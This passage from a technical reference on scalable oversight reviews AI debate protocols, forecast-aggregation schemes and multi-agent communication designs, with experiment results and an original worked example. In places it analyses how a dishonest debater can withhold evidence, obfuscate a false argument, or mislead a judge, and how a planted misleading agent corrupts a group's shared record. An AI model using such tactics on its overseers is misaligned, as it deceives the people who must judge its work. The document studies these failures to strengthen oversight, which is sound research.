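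Debate assumes that the honest debater can find the winning argument. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note that in the original theory the honest debater may need to simulate an exponential number of steps. They design protocols in which a manageable number is enough. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) makes a milder version of the same assumption, that the right answer is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI.

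This assumption fails for joint knowledge, and extra computing power can't fix that. Ann could think about the order forever without finding out what was delivered. *AI safety via debate* compares the debaters' power with the judge's, but the connector question depends on what each debater has seen. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), an early model of such debates, mentions debaters with different and imperfect observations only as a possible extension.

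### When the debaters know something the judge doesn't

In the best-known experiment with people, the debaters knew facts that the judge didn't. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science fiction stories that the judges hadn't read. Two debaters who had the full story argued for different answers. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. They could quote up to 250 characters of the story each turn, and the software marked the quotations as genuine. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge spoke with only one expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

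Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies, although an average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story. In just over half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest expert. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence. Still, in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked or misused evidence in the story. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were right about equally often in debates (78%) and consultancies (80%).

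Debate can therefore move facts from the debaters to the judge. Michael and colleagues say they have not shown that it extracts all of the debaters' knowledge. They worry that a debate could end in a stalemate if the best arguments are too complex for the judge. Splitting the facts between debaters raises a further problem, which their experiment couldn't reveal because both debaters had read the same story.

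*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human judges with weaker language models and added tasks such as mathematics and coding. Later reviews of the results describe the gains from debate as small or absent when the judge could see the same information as the debaters. Much of debate's early success may therefore have come from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than helping her reason.

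### The experiments of 2026

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether debate still helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. A strong model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defended its solution. The same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judged whether the solution was right. The consultancy condition had no critic. The scores, from 0 to 100, average how well the judge recognized right solutions and how well it recognized wrong ones.

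| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from adding the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (could be due to chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (could be due to chance) |

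The critic helped mainly by stopping the judge from approving wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better, and the judge tended to summarize its objections without checking them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that, with only five pairings, this is a hypothesis. They also found that nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement and that rebuttals made no measurable difference, which makes sense for a task where all the information is available from the start. When the facts are split between debaters, rebuttals could matter much more, because a debater may not know which of its facts are relevant until it has heard the other's.

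In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied judges who start out with opinions. They collected 507 human judgments about recent or little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

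| Judge | Procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

People improved with debate and not with consultancy. But the consultancy group started ten points higher, so the two groups finished only about nine points apart, and 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Some AI judges improved and others got worse, though the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. When several human judges voted with weights, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. When similar judges discussed their verdicts, those in the minority changed their minds more often if they were right than if they were wrong, which resembles what happened in Wynn's groups.

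Neither experiment gave the two debaters different facts. In the first, everyone saw the same problem. In the second, the debaters were copies of one model with no private sources. Such designs can test whether an argument helps a judge, but not whether two debaters can pool what they know. *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* (Young, 2026) suggests that differences in what the debaters know could matter a great deal. Young represents each model's knowledge as a subspace, the equivalent of a plane in many dimensions, and derives an exact formula for the advantage of debate from the angles between the two subspaces. If both models learned from identical data, debate reduces to something like ordinary feedback from a single model.

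### The connector example as a debate

None of these experiments splits the facts between the debaters, so the following analysis of the connector example is original to this reference. The connectors are as likely to match as not, and the judge has seen neither the order nor the part. She assigns Ann to argue that the connectors match and Ben to argue that they don't. Ann speaks first, and both debaters care only about winning.

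Suppose first that the judge can check the facts. Ann has the order form and Ben has a photograph of the part. Each can withhold evidence but can't forge it. If the judge infers nothing from silence, she tosses a coin unless she has seen both documents.

Under this rule, Ann has only a 25% chance of winning if she shows the form, because Ben can compare it with his photograph. If the types differ, he shows the photograph and wins, and if they match, he shows nothing and still wins half the time. If Ann shows nothing, the judge has to toss a coin whatever Ben does, so her chance is 50%. She therefore keeps the form hidden, and the judge learns nothing.

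Now suppose the judge announces that a debater who shows no document loses. Ann shows the form because she would certainly lose otherwise. Ben would then lose if he showed nothing, so he shows the photograph, and the judge sees the answer for herself.

If the judge can't check the facts, Ben can wait until Ann names a type and then name the other one. Replying doesn't help Ann, because she has never seen the part and can't point to anything wrong in what he said. Lying is therefore easier here than refuting a lie. The table shows how often the judge is right.

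| Can the judge check the facts? | What the judge does | What the debaters do | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Treats silence as no evidence | Ann shows nothing | 50% |
| Yes | Rules against anyone who shows nothing | Both show their documents | 100% |
| No | Believes what she hears | Ben always names the other type | 50% |
| No | Ignores what she hears | It makes no difference | 50% |

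When both debaters must write down the types they saw before either hears the other, Ben loses the advantage of speaking second. If types A and B were equally likely in both places, neither debater would then gain or lose by lying. But if type A has a 60% chance in both places and the judge believes both notes, Ben does best to write "B" whatever he saw, because Ann probably saw type A.

### What economists know about checkable evidence

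Economists call the first kind of evidence verifiable. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025), following Milgrom and Roberts, defines a verifiable message as a set of possibilities that must include the true one. Ben may say "type A or type B", which is true and useless, but he can't say "type B" when the part is type A.

Paul Milgrom's 1981 argument explains why people often reveal such evidence without being required to. If sellers can prove how good their products are, the seller of the best product will do so, and buyers will conclude that anyone who shows no proof has something worse. The seller of the second-best product then wants to show proof too, and so on, until buyers assume that any product without proof is the worst.

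This works for Ben but not for Ann. Once Ann has shown an order for type A, a type B part is good news for Ben and a type A part is bad news, so a skeptical judge can take his silence as an admission that the part is type A. Before that, neither type is good or bad news for Ann. Whatever she knows, she has no special reason to come forward, so the judge can't infer anything from her silence. She therefore has to announce a rule in advance.

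Competition between the debaters doesn't solve this by itself. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) proves that when people with opposed interests try to influence a decision-maker, there is always an equilibrium in which they reveal everything. But in that model, each person commits in advance to how much they will reveal and can reveal the whole truth alone, whereas Ann and Ben each have only half of it.

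The rule against silence depends on both debaters having a document to show. If Ben never saw the part, the judge will declare a match and be wrong half the time. A judge who knows which two documents matter could also just ask for both. Debate is more useful when each side holds thousands of documents and nobody knows which ones belong together. Once Ann has cited a document, Ben has a reason to search his own for one that, combined with hers, defeats her claim, but no reason to volunteer one that would support it.

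### Rules for debaters who don't know each other's evidence

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) allows debaters to have private evidence. In its main example, a politician wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage mostly went with higher or lower productivity. One economist wants an increase and another opposes it. One side has 32 historical cases in its favor and the other has 8, but the politician doesn't know which side has more and has time to check only four from each, a number both economists can easily produce.

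The politician can still find out which economist has more cases. She announces a random ranking of every possible set of four cases and promises to side with whoever presents the higher-ranked set. The economist with 32 cases can choose among 35,960 sets and the other among only 70, so the one with fewer cases wins about 0.2% of the time (70 in 36,030). Each economist does best by presenting their highest-ranked set, so neither needs to know the other's cases. In general, the error under this rule shrinks in proportion to the ratio between the two sides' options. If the debaters can see each other's options, a different rule makes it shrink much faster.

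This method measures how much evidence each side has, which helps when more evidence means a better case. With the connectors, each side always has exactly one document, so ranking the sides by amount of evidence would pick the winner at random. The judge has to consider the two documents together. Heckett and Conitzer's framework permits rules that depend on both debaters' evidence, but they prove that deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete, so making that decision may be impractical in large cases.

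### What the protocols with proofs guarantee

Computer scientists have spent several years on a different weakness of debate, called the obfuscated argument. Suppose Ann splits a false claim into a hundred smaller ones, exactly one of which is wrong. Ben knows the argument fails somewhere, but neither he nor Ann can tell where. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) deals with this by letting Ben give each smaller claim a probability of being true, so he no longer has to find the wrong one.

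The guarantee holds only for stable arguments, in which small errors in the parts don't overturn the whole, and only on average over many questions. It ensures that Ben has a good reply to each dishonest strategy Ann might choose, but the reply may depend on her strategy in complicated ways.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes the last two limitations. In one of its examples, a claim is true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Ann says that 66 of them are correct and support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 are, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Ben doesn't need to know which ones. If he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one in four chance of finding an error.

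If Ann had said that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single error could change the result, and Ben might have to check all 50. The protocol therefore lets him object that her argument is too sensitive, and if he is right, she loses. Li and colleagues measure this with a number ρ, called fractional block sensitivity, which is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. If every step has a sensitivity of at most ρ and the argument has d levels, one run catches a false answer with a probability of at least

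1/ρ^d.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, each run has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer, so about 190 runs catch it with 95% probability. Checking everything would require looking at 99³, or about 970,000, statements. The guarantee applies to each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses human judgment only by asking for verdicts can do substantially better.

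Half of this proof allows debaters with different information. The protection against false answers holds whatever Ann knows, and Ben only has to understand how the argument fits together. In the connector example, Ann would split the question into "type A was ordered" and "type A was delivered". If her overall answer is wrong, exactly one of these statements must be wrong, and Ben picks it half the time. The judge must then be able to check the statement Ben picks.

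The other half of the proof guarantees that an honest Ann can always win, but only if she can solve every part of the problem herself. She can't do that here because she doesn't know what was delivered. In the theory, both debaters and the judge also get the same question and can ask for the same human verdicts, so it can't represent a fact that only Ben has seen.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) does give the debaters different information, but one of them has all the evidence needed for the answer. That debater holds a witness, a piece of evidence that makes the answer easy to check, and the opponent doesn't. The paper proves limits on the first debater's ability to win without revealing the witness. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' earlier version, the first debater also has the witness but announces it to everyone at the start.

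Adding more facts creates a second difficulty for Li and colleagues' protocol. The connector question has a sensitivity of 2. But if the answer depends on whether the number of true facts among a hundred is even or odd, changing any one of them changes the answer, so the sensitivity is 100. Under a sensitivity limit of 4, Ben could object to Ann's argument and win even if every statement in it were true.

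## What should an overseer ask for besides an answer?

Most methods for combining answers ask each participant only for the probability of the answer. Neyman and Roughgarden could guarantee good results from such forecasts only by restricting how the experts' evidence fits together. In *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*, Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025) instead change the questions, so that the overseer can also ask experts what they expect other experts to say.

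### One extra question

Suppose three engineers forecast how far a project will go over budget, in thousands of dollars. All have read the same supplier's quote, which adds 4. Each also knows of one further change in cost that the others don't. The changes are independent, each is zero on average, and the overrun is their sum.

| Engineer | Shared change | Private change | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
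| 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The true overrun is 4 + 1 − 2 + 3 = 6, but the overseer sees only the forecasts 5, 2 and 7. Adding them gives 14, because this counts the shared change three times. No other formula is sure to work either, because a shared change of 1 and private changes of 4, 1 and 6 would give the same forecasts but an overrun of 12.

Now the overseer asks engineer 1 what engineer 2 will forecast. Engineer 1 knows the shared change and expects engineer 2's private change to be zero, so engineer 1 answers 4. The overseer subtracts 4 from each forecast to get the private changes, then adds them to the shared 4 and gets 6.

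Without the extra question, more experts make the problem harder. Frongillo and colleagues measure error as a share of the expected squared error of someone who ignores the experts. If all the changes are normally distributed with equal variance, the best use of three experts' forecasts leaves an error of 25%. With 100 experts, the error is 96%, because any mistake about the shared change is multiplied by almost 100. The extra question reduces the error to zero for any number of experts.

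### Making honest answers pay

Engineer 1 needs a reason to answer the extra question honestly. The overseer can pay engineer 2 according to how close their forecast is to the actual overrun, measured by squared error, and pay engineer 1 according to how close their prediction is to that forecast. Engineer 2 then does best by forecasting honestly, so engineer 1 does best by predicting that forecast honestly.

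Frongillo and colleagues allow any set of questions that the overseer can order so that the payment for each answer depends only on the real outcome and on answers already secured. The payment must also make the honest answer the best one. They call such sets DAG-elicitable, after directed acyclic graphs, which are diagrams whose arrows never form a loop. Honesty is then the only equilibrium. The overseer can still collect all the answers at once and calculate the payments when the outcome is known.

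The work of answering extra questions depends on how many there are, how deeply an expert must reason, and how many people's beliefs matter to a single answer. A forecast of the overrun has depth 1, a prediction of someone's forecast has depth 2, and a prediction of that prediction has depth 3. Depth and the number of people can vary independently. An expert who has to predict the sum of everyone else's forecasts reasons only to depth 2 but must consider the whole group, while two experts who predict each other's predictions can reason to great depth without considering anyone else.

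### How many questions are enough?

In the general model, any group of experts may share a piece of information that nobody outside the group has. The pieces are independent, and the overseer wants their sum. Frongillo and colleagues prove that n questions are enough for n experts, even though there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible groups.

The overseer puts the experts in order and asks each one how much of the total they expect to be left after subtracting the earlier experts' answers, which they haven't heard. Engineer 1 has no earlier answers to subtract and says 5. Engineer 2 forecasts a total of 2, expects engineer 1 to have said 4, and answers −2. Engineer 3 forecasts a total of 7, expects the other two to have said 4 and 0, and answers 3. The three answers add up to 5 − 2 + 3 = 6.

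The engineers could also reach 6 by taking turns updating a running forecast, which would go from 5 to 3 to 6. This is easier for engineer 3, who no longer has to guess what engineer 2 guessed about engineer 1, but each engineer has to wait for the previous one to finish.

If the overseer can ask n experts only d questions in total, the lowest error any method can guarantee is 1 − d/n. With ten experts and three questions, that is 70%. In the worst case, the experts' knowledge doesn't overlap and each can resolve a tenth of the uncertainty, so each expert the overseer doesn't ask adds another tenth to the error.

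The overseer may instead be able to ask plenty of questions, but the experts may not be able to reason very deeply or about very many people. The table compares the two limits for 101 experts. The last column comes from a formula in the paper and assumes that the overseer takes a weighted sum of the answers.

| d | Error with d questions | Error with unlimited questions, each at most d deep and about at most d people |
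|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 96% |
| 2 | 98% | 86% |
| 3 | 97% | 71% |
| 10 | 90% | at most 7% |
| 20 | 80% | at most 0.1% |

The error falls quickly once d passes the square root of the number of experts, which is about 10 here. Frongillo and colleagues find this encouraging, but their construction uses a separate question for every group of up to d experts. For 101 experts, that means 5,151 questions when d is 2 and more than 20 trillion when d is 10. The method with only 101 questions requires the last expert to reason about the other 100. Neither method is practical for 101 experts, though both are manageable for three or four.

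### Predicting other people's probabilities

Asking forecasters to predict each other's forecasts also helps with some yes-or-no questions. *Peer Expectation in Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Kong, 2024) considers two weather forecasters, one of whom knows everything the other does. One says there is a 70% chance of rain and the other says 30%, and the overseer can't tell which is better informed. Suppose both expect the other to say 30%. The forecaster who said 70% has predicted the other's forecast exactly, so the overseer should go with 70%. This rule reduces the worst-case regret from 0.0225 to zero. If the forecasters' evidence is instead independent given the answer, the worst-case regret falls from at least 0.0225 to about 0.0026, because the predictions help the overseer estimate the prior.

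The results with people are weaker. In *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021) prove that in a large enough population, people's beliefs together with their predictions of the average belief reveal the truth, if the average belief would differ between the possible answers. They also asked 199 people to place digital artworks in one of four price ranges and to predict what others would say. Their method was off by 1.25 ranges on average, against 1.50 for choosing the range with the highest average probability. But it named the right range for only five of the 20 artworks, and always choosing the second-cheapest range would have been off by 0.85 on average.

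A well-known rule of this kind picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted. Asked which US state is closest to Africa, people who know it is Maine also expect most others to say Florida, so Maine turns out more popular than predicted. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) adapts the rule to language models by estimating the predictions from how often the models' answers coincide. The paper proves that, if the models' errors are independent and no model does worse than guessing, the rule favors the right answer no more on average than a plain vote does. It suggests that models are less prone than human crowds to the shared misconceptions that the rule corrects. A version that reverses the correction beat voting in the paper's tests.

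### Why the connectors need different questions

The costs in the budget example can be added together, but the connector types are informative only in combination. With even odds, Ann forecasts 50% and expects Ben to forecast 50%, whatever she saw. If the overseer asks them in order, Ann says 50%, Ben says he expects nothing to be left over, and the total is 50%. Expectations about expectations also stay at 50%, however many levels the overseer asks about, as Kong points out for an equivalent example.

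The problem is more general, as a short argument original to this reference shows. Suppose the overseer rewards answers under the rules above and the only outcome it can score against is whether the connectors match. Ann can't learn anything about that outcome from her type, so her best answer to any question scored against it is the same whether she is type A or type B. The same is true of Ben. Questions at the next level are scored against the outcome and against these answers, which don't vary with type, so the best answers to them don't vary either, and the same holds at every later level. Therefore no set of such questions, however large, can reveal anything about the types.

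With uneven odds, the extra question does reveal the prior chance of a match, which corrected pooling needs. If type A has a 60% chance in both places, that prior is 52%, and Ann and Ben each expect the other to say 52%, whichever type they saw. But the rule still gives the wrong result, because their evidence isn't independent given the answer.

Pan, Chen and Kong (2023), in *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information*, reach a similar result for experts who recommend yes or no and predict each other's recommendation. If the overseer knows nothing about how the evidence fits together, the predictions don't improve the best worst-case guarantee, which the overseer can get by always following the first expert. The proof uses two situations much like the connector example. The experts make the same recommendations and predictions in both, but when they disagree, the right answer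 is yes in one and no in the other.

The overseer therefore has to ask separately which type was ordered and which was delivered. A conditional question also works. If the overseer asks Ann how likely a match is given that type A was delivered, her answer of 100% or 0% reveals what she saw. People may find such questions difficult in less simple cases. Chen and colleagues avoid questions about hypothetical states of the world because experiments show that people reason about them poorly.

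Paying for these answers separately requires something to check them against, as market contracts on the components do. An overseer could instead pay Ann and Ben jointly if the types they report lead to the right verdict on the match. If Ben is honest, Ann is paid only if she is honest too, and then she always is. This scheme falls outside Frongillo and colleagues' framework because each person's payment depends on the other's answer. Honesty is also no longer the only equilibrium, since Ann gains nothing by telling the truth if Ben names a type at random.

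### Who should speak first?

Ann and Ben each have one fact to report, so it doesn't matter who speaks first. The order matters when one party holds many facts and only the other knows which of them is needed. The simplest case is the index problem from communication complexity, the study of how many bits people must exchange to work something out together. One party holds a table of K yes-or-no entries, and the other knows which entry the question is about.

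If only the table's holder may send a message, the message must contain about K bits. If two different tables led to the same message, anyone who needed an entry where they differ would get the wrong answer for one of them, so each of the 2ᴷ possible tables needs its own message. Allowing a small chance of error doesn't change the order of magnitude. If the other party speaks first, naming the entry they need takes log₂ K bits, rounded up, and the reply takes one more. For a table of 1,024 entries, that is 11 bits instead of about 1,024.

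Chu and Shen tested whether language models benefit from asking first. One agent had a maintenance manual that listed, for each of 16 or 64 error codes, whether the machine needed service. Another agent knew which code had appeared. A fresh copy of the same model read their messages and answered. The messages could total at most 64 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. These are the results for the larger Qwen model.

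| How the facts reach the reader | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| A fixed rule sends as many entries as fit | 74 |
| The agent with the manual chooses which entries to send | 69 |
| The other agent names the code first | 100 |
| Everyone knows the code from the start (fixed rule) | 100 |

The fixed rule allowed room for seven entries, and these included the right one in only 29 cases, so at least 45 of its 74 right answers were guesses. The agent that chose for itself sent fewer entries, 4.9 on average, and included the right one 19 times. The last row shows that asking first helped only because the agent with the manual didn't know the code.

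### When asking first isn't worth it

The advantage also depends on how the agents write their messages. In the first format, each entry had its own label, which took up space. Chu and Shen then had a program pack the manual into hexadecimal digits, each encoding four entries in an agreed order. The whole 64-entry manual and the code then fit in at most 33 tokens, and the reader got all 50 test cases right, as it did when the other agent asked first.

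Asking first shortens the messages but uses more computation. In the 64-token test, it reduced the tokens delivered per case from 61 to 28, but it took three model calls instead of one and raised total use from about 4,700 tokens to 12,200. An overseer who can easily send everything may not need to ask first.

But a model can receive all the facts it needs and still get the answer wrong. With 1,024 entries, the packed manual fitted into 251 tokens and reached the reader complete in all 25 cases. The reader answered only 22 correctly, and was confident in two of its three wrong answers. When Chu and Shen gave it eight times as much room to reason about the same prompts, it got all 25 right, so it had needed more reasoning to find the relevant digit, not more facts. Asking first also got all 25 right with a 64-token limit on messages, though it used about eight times as much computation as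 the original attempt.

Asking first also fails when the question is missing or incomplete. Google's small Gemma model left out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges, usually by sending an empty message, and got 35 cases right, compared with 37 under the fixed rule. The reader was correct in all 16 cases where both the code and the right entry reached it. The smaller Qwen model sometimes left out the code too, and the reader then often gave a wrong answer with complete certainty. An overseer can catch this omission by checking the messages, but not by checking the confidence of the final answer.

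Taking turns can also lead agents to leave out facts when the length limit is tight. In the compatibility task, the agent with the order spoke first and had 21 tokens. Its three relevant facts would have fitted into 19, but the instructions advised it to send at most two. The larger Qwen model got 53 of 60 cases right this way, and all 60 when the agents chose their facts separately with 32 tokens each. All seven errors came after an agent left out a relevant fact.

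### Knowing what to ask

In these tests, somebody always knew what to ask for, because one agent had the error code and the agents knew it referred to an entry in the manual. An overseer can ask what is left over after the earlier answers without knowing which part to name, but such questions work only when the parts can be added together. An overseer who doesn't know which parts are relevant can't write a question about facts that matter in combination.

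The overseer can try to give this problem to the participants by asking each one what else they would need to know. Ann would say "the type that was delivered", because she can tell from the question about a match what is missing. In the evacuation task from HiddenBench, the agent who knows that the river is just below the bridge might ask whether the water will rise, but the agent who knows only that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel has much less reason to ask about a fire.

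## Which communication designs help models pool facts?

An agent that doesn't know which of its facts matter may still state them if someone asks at the right moment. An overseer can therefore have a program run the exchange and decide who speaks next, what the others see and what the group keeps afterwards. HiddenBench's exchange-then-decide procedure is a simple example, with steps fixed in advance. Other designs adapt to the discussion, and some have models send each other the numbers they compute as they read, rather than text.

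### A program that picks the next speaker

*Consilience* runs each round of a discussion as follows.

1. Every agent gives a probability for each option, based on its own facts and everything said so far.
2. A program averages these forecasts and scores the state of the discussion. The score is worse if the group is uncertain or divided, if the last message repeated old points or added no evidence, if the discussion is long, or if the group has become confident early without new evidence.
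3. A controller picks one of four requests: test the leading option, explain a disagreement, share a new fact, or give concise evidence for or against an option. The first two go to the agent whose forecast differs most from the average, and the other two go to the agent that has spoken least.
4. A statistical test checks the controller's choice, and the chosen agent replies.

When the discussion ends, the agents vote. The controller can be a set of fixed rules, a small neural network or a language model.

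The test relies on conformal calibration, which uses past cases to set a limit that a new case will probably stay within. Suppose the designers run 19 practice discussions. At a given round of each, they try all four requests from the same point and record the controller's regret, which is how much worse the score was after its choice than after the best request. They set the limit at the 18th smallest of the 19 regrets. If a new discussion is of the same kind as the practice ones, its regret is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance (18 in 20) of staying within the limit. When the regret is above the limit, the program uses the best request instead.

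This guarantee applies to the score in each round separately. It doesn't ensure that the final answer is right or establish when the group should stop. Measuring regret also requires trying every request, so the program could simply use the best one each time. On the same 12 models, the controller with fixed rules averaged 83.0% on HiddenBench with the test and 82.4% without it. Agents that just took turns averaged about 27%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the requests and the choice of speaker.

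Asking the quietest agent mattered most. Removing the request for concise evidence lowered accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average, and removing the request for a new fact lowered it by 3.8. Removing the request to explain disagreements made no difference. Stopping early also lowered accuracy. In a test with Qwen3-8B that picked at random among the requests within the limit, two controllers that averaged nearly ten rounds got 83% of tasks right, while two that averaged three to six rounds got about 64%.

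A single model given all the facts from the start averaged 70%. Guided groups scored higher, but much of their lead came from weaker models. Qwen3-4B scored 36.9% with all the facts and 73.3% in a guided group, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 95.4% and 100%. The groups also used far more model calls. With four agents, trying four requests takes at least 20 calls per round (four messages and 16 revised forecasts). A fairer comparison would give one model all the facts and as many calls.

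### Right answers from a faulty record

A group can answer correctly and still get the facts wrong. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, tested this with medical cases and disaster reports. In the medical cases, each agent held a different part of a patient's history. One agent also held plausible but false evidence for a wrong answer, and the group's shared notes contained false facts supporting the same answer. The table shows averages over seven models and three sets of questions. ReGround is the procedure Wan and colleagues propose.

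| | Ordinary collaboration | ReGround | One model with the complete, correct record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the misleading agent | 14.3% | 58.1% | 74.6% |
| Reconstructing the facts | 43.1% | 73.8% | 87.9% |
| Answering the question | 64.7% | 73.6% | 87.3% |

Groups often got the answer right because the question didn't depend on the false facts. In tests with two of the models, false facts appeared in 14% to 19% of the explanations for right answers and in 61% to 72% of those for wrong ones. But the errors stayed in the record, where they could affect the next question. Wan and colleagues took 100 medical cases in which the group had answered correctly but kept some false information, and asked for a full clinical plan for each. In 43, the plan was inconsistent with one based on the correct record. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation, since a model can write different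 plans from the same facts.

Even when all the facts were true, splitting them among agents lowered GPT-4o's scores. On questions that the shared notes were enough to answer, its score for reconstructing the facts fell from 88% to 58%, but its score for answers fell only from 94% to 88%. One right answer is therefore weak evidence that a group has pooled what it knows.

ReGround tries to repair the record before anyone answers.

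1. It sets the shared notes aside and looks for two agents whose private facts conflict. The other agents give evidence for and against each, and the one with less support becomes a suspect. After several repetitions, it checks the suspects against the evidence of the remaining agents and picks the one that is misleading.
2. It breaks the shared notes into single facts, keeps those that the trusted agents' evidence supports, and adds the trusted agents' own facts.
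3. It answers the question from this new record.

The timing of shared notes matters. Showing them to agents before the agents had discussed their private evidence helped little when the notes were accurate, and lowered the agents' accuracy when the notes were inaccurate.

The first step relies on agents checking one another, which works less well when each fact has only one witness. If Ann alone saw the order and false notes contradict her, nobody else can confirm what she saw. ReGround also benefits in the main test from there being exactly one misleading agent. When several agents were misleading, it still raised the score from 45.2% to 60.8%.

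### Dividing up a long document or a search

*Tree of Agents* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) splits a long text among five agents. Each agent reads its own part, notes the relevant evidence and suggests an answer. It then sees the others' notes and chooses which of their parts to read in full. It reads these in every possible order, because the order can change how a model interprets a story, but abandons an order as soon as a part turns out to be useless. Finally, the agents vote.

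Five copies of Llama-3.1-8B, each given part of a book, correctly answered 54.3% of multiple-choice questions about detective stories and 45.0% about longer novels. When they voted after reading only their own parts, they got 33.0% and 34.3%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger 2024 model that could read each book whole, scored 55.7% and 45.7%. Yu and colleagues didn't test Llama on whole books, so the results don't show whether splitting a text helps a model that can read all of it.

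The result for the novels also depended heavily on the number of agents. Three agents scored 25% and seven scored 28%, while guessing among the four options would score about 25%. With only 100 questions per test, the higher score with five agents may be partly luck.

Agents that search separately can share their findings too. In *AgentFugue* (Hu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), several agents work on the same question and share a hub run by a small language model. Whenever an agent has done a certain amount of work, the hub writes a short note on what that agent established, tried and ruled out. Another agent that sees the note can ask the hub a question and specify which stretch of work to look in. The hub then reads the full record of that stretch and writes a reply, so the agent asks for information before receiving it, as in Chu and Shen's manual test.

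On BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, two agents based on DeepSeek-v4-Flash scored 71.2% with the hub, against 56.2% for a single agent. A pair that searched separately and combined its results at the end scored 59.0%, so a second searcher alone doesn't explain the gain. Part of the gain may come from training, because Hu and colleagues trained the hub's model on how well agents did with its notes. BrowseComp also doesn't test whether agents can pool split facts, since any one agent could in principle have found everything. Accuracy peaked when the hub had a budget of 32,000 tokens and fell with smaller and larger budgets.

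### Passing internal states instead of words

As a language model reads, it computes lists of numbers called keys and values for every token at each layer, and uses them to process later tokens. The KV cache stores these keys and values. A second copy of the same model can continue from the cache without reading the text, but a different model usually can't, because it represents the same content with different numbers.

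In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, called an adapter, to translate one model's memory into another's. They first trained it to reproduce the numbers the receiving model would have computed from the same text, then to help that model give good answers.

They tested the adapter on questions that need facts from two documents. Agents A and B each read one of these documents, mixed with irrelevant ones, before anyone had asked a question. Agent C then got the question, more irrelevant documents and the memories of A and B. The table shows the results when A and B were 8-billion-parameter models and C had 4 billion parameters.

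| What C receives | Exactly right answers |
|---|---|
| The memories of A and B | 56.0% |
| The full text of their documents, labeled by agent | 23.8% |
| All the documents together as plain text | 35.9% |

C had the same evidence in all three cases, so these scores don't show that memories carry more information than text. The second and third rows differ only in how the documents were presented, and that alone changed the score by 12 points. Chen and colleagues also trained the adapter on about 20,000 questions of this type but describe no such training for the text versions, so the adapter may simply have taught C to answer in the expected form. To separate the two effects, they would have to train C on the text as well.

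The other tests, in which both models could read the question, also suggest that training affects which method works better. Memories beat written messages for all six pairs of Qwen models on the three benchmarks closest to the training tasks. Written messages won for all six pairs on a broad knowledge test that wasn't part of the training, although memories won on another test of this kind.

Chen and colleagues also used two copies of one model to measure how much of a 288-part memory a receiver needs. On school mathematics problems, a receiver with access to the problem scored 88.3% with ten parts of the memory and 91.7% with all 288. Without access to the problem, its accuracy was still low with 150 parts and reached 83.4% with 250. A sender can therefore trim a memory much more safely when it contains information the receiver already has than when it contains facts only the sender has.

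In *Cache Merging as a Convergent Replicated State for Multi-Agent Latent Reasoning*, Baquero and Brito (2026) join the memories of copies of one model without training. They wrote 100 problems, each in two halves, such as "Alice is 3× as old as Bob" and "Together they are 40". The model solved 5% of the problems when given only the first half, 2% when given only the second, and all of them when given both as text. The halves are therefore almost as complementary as the connector facts.

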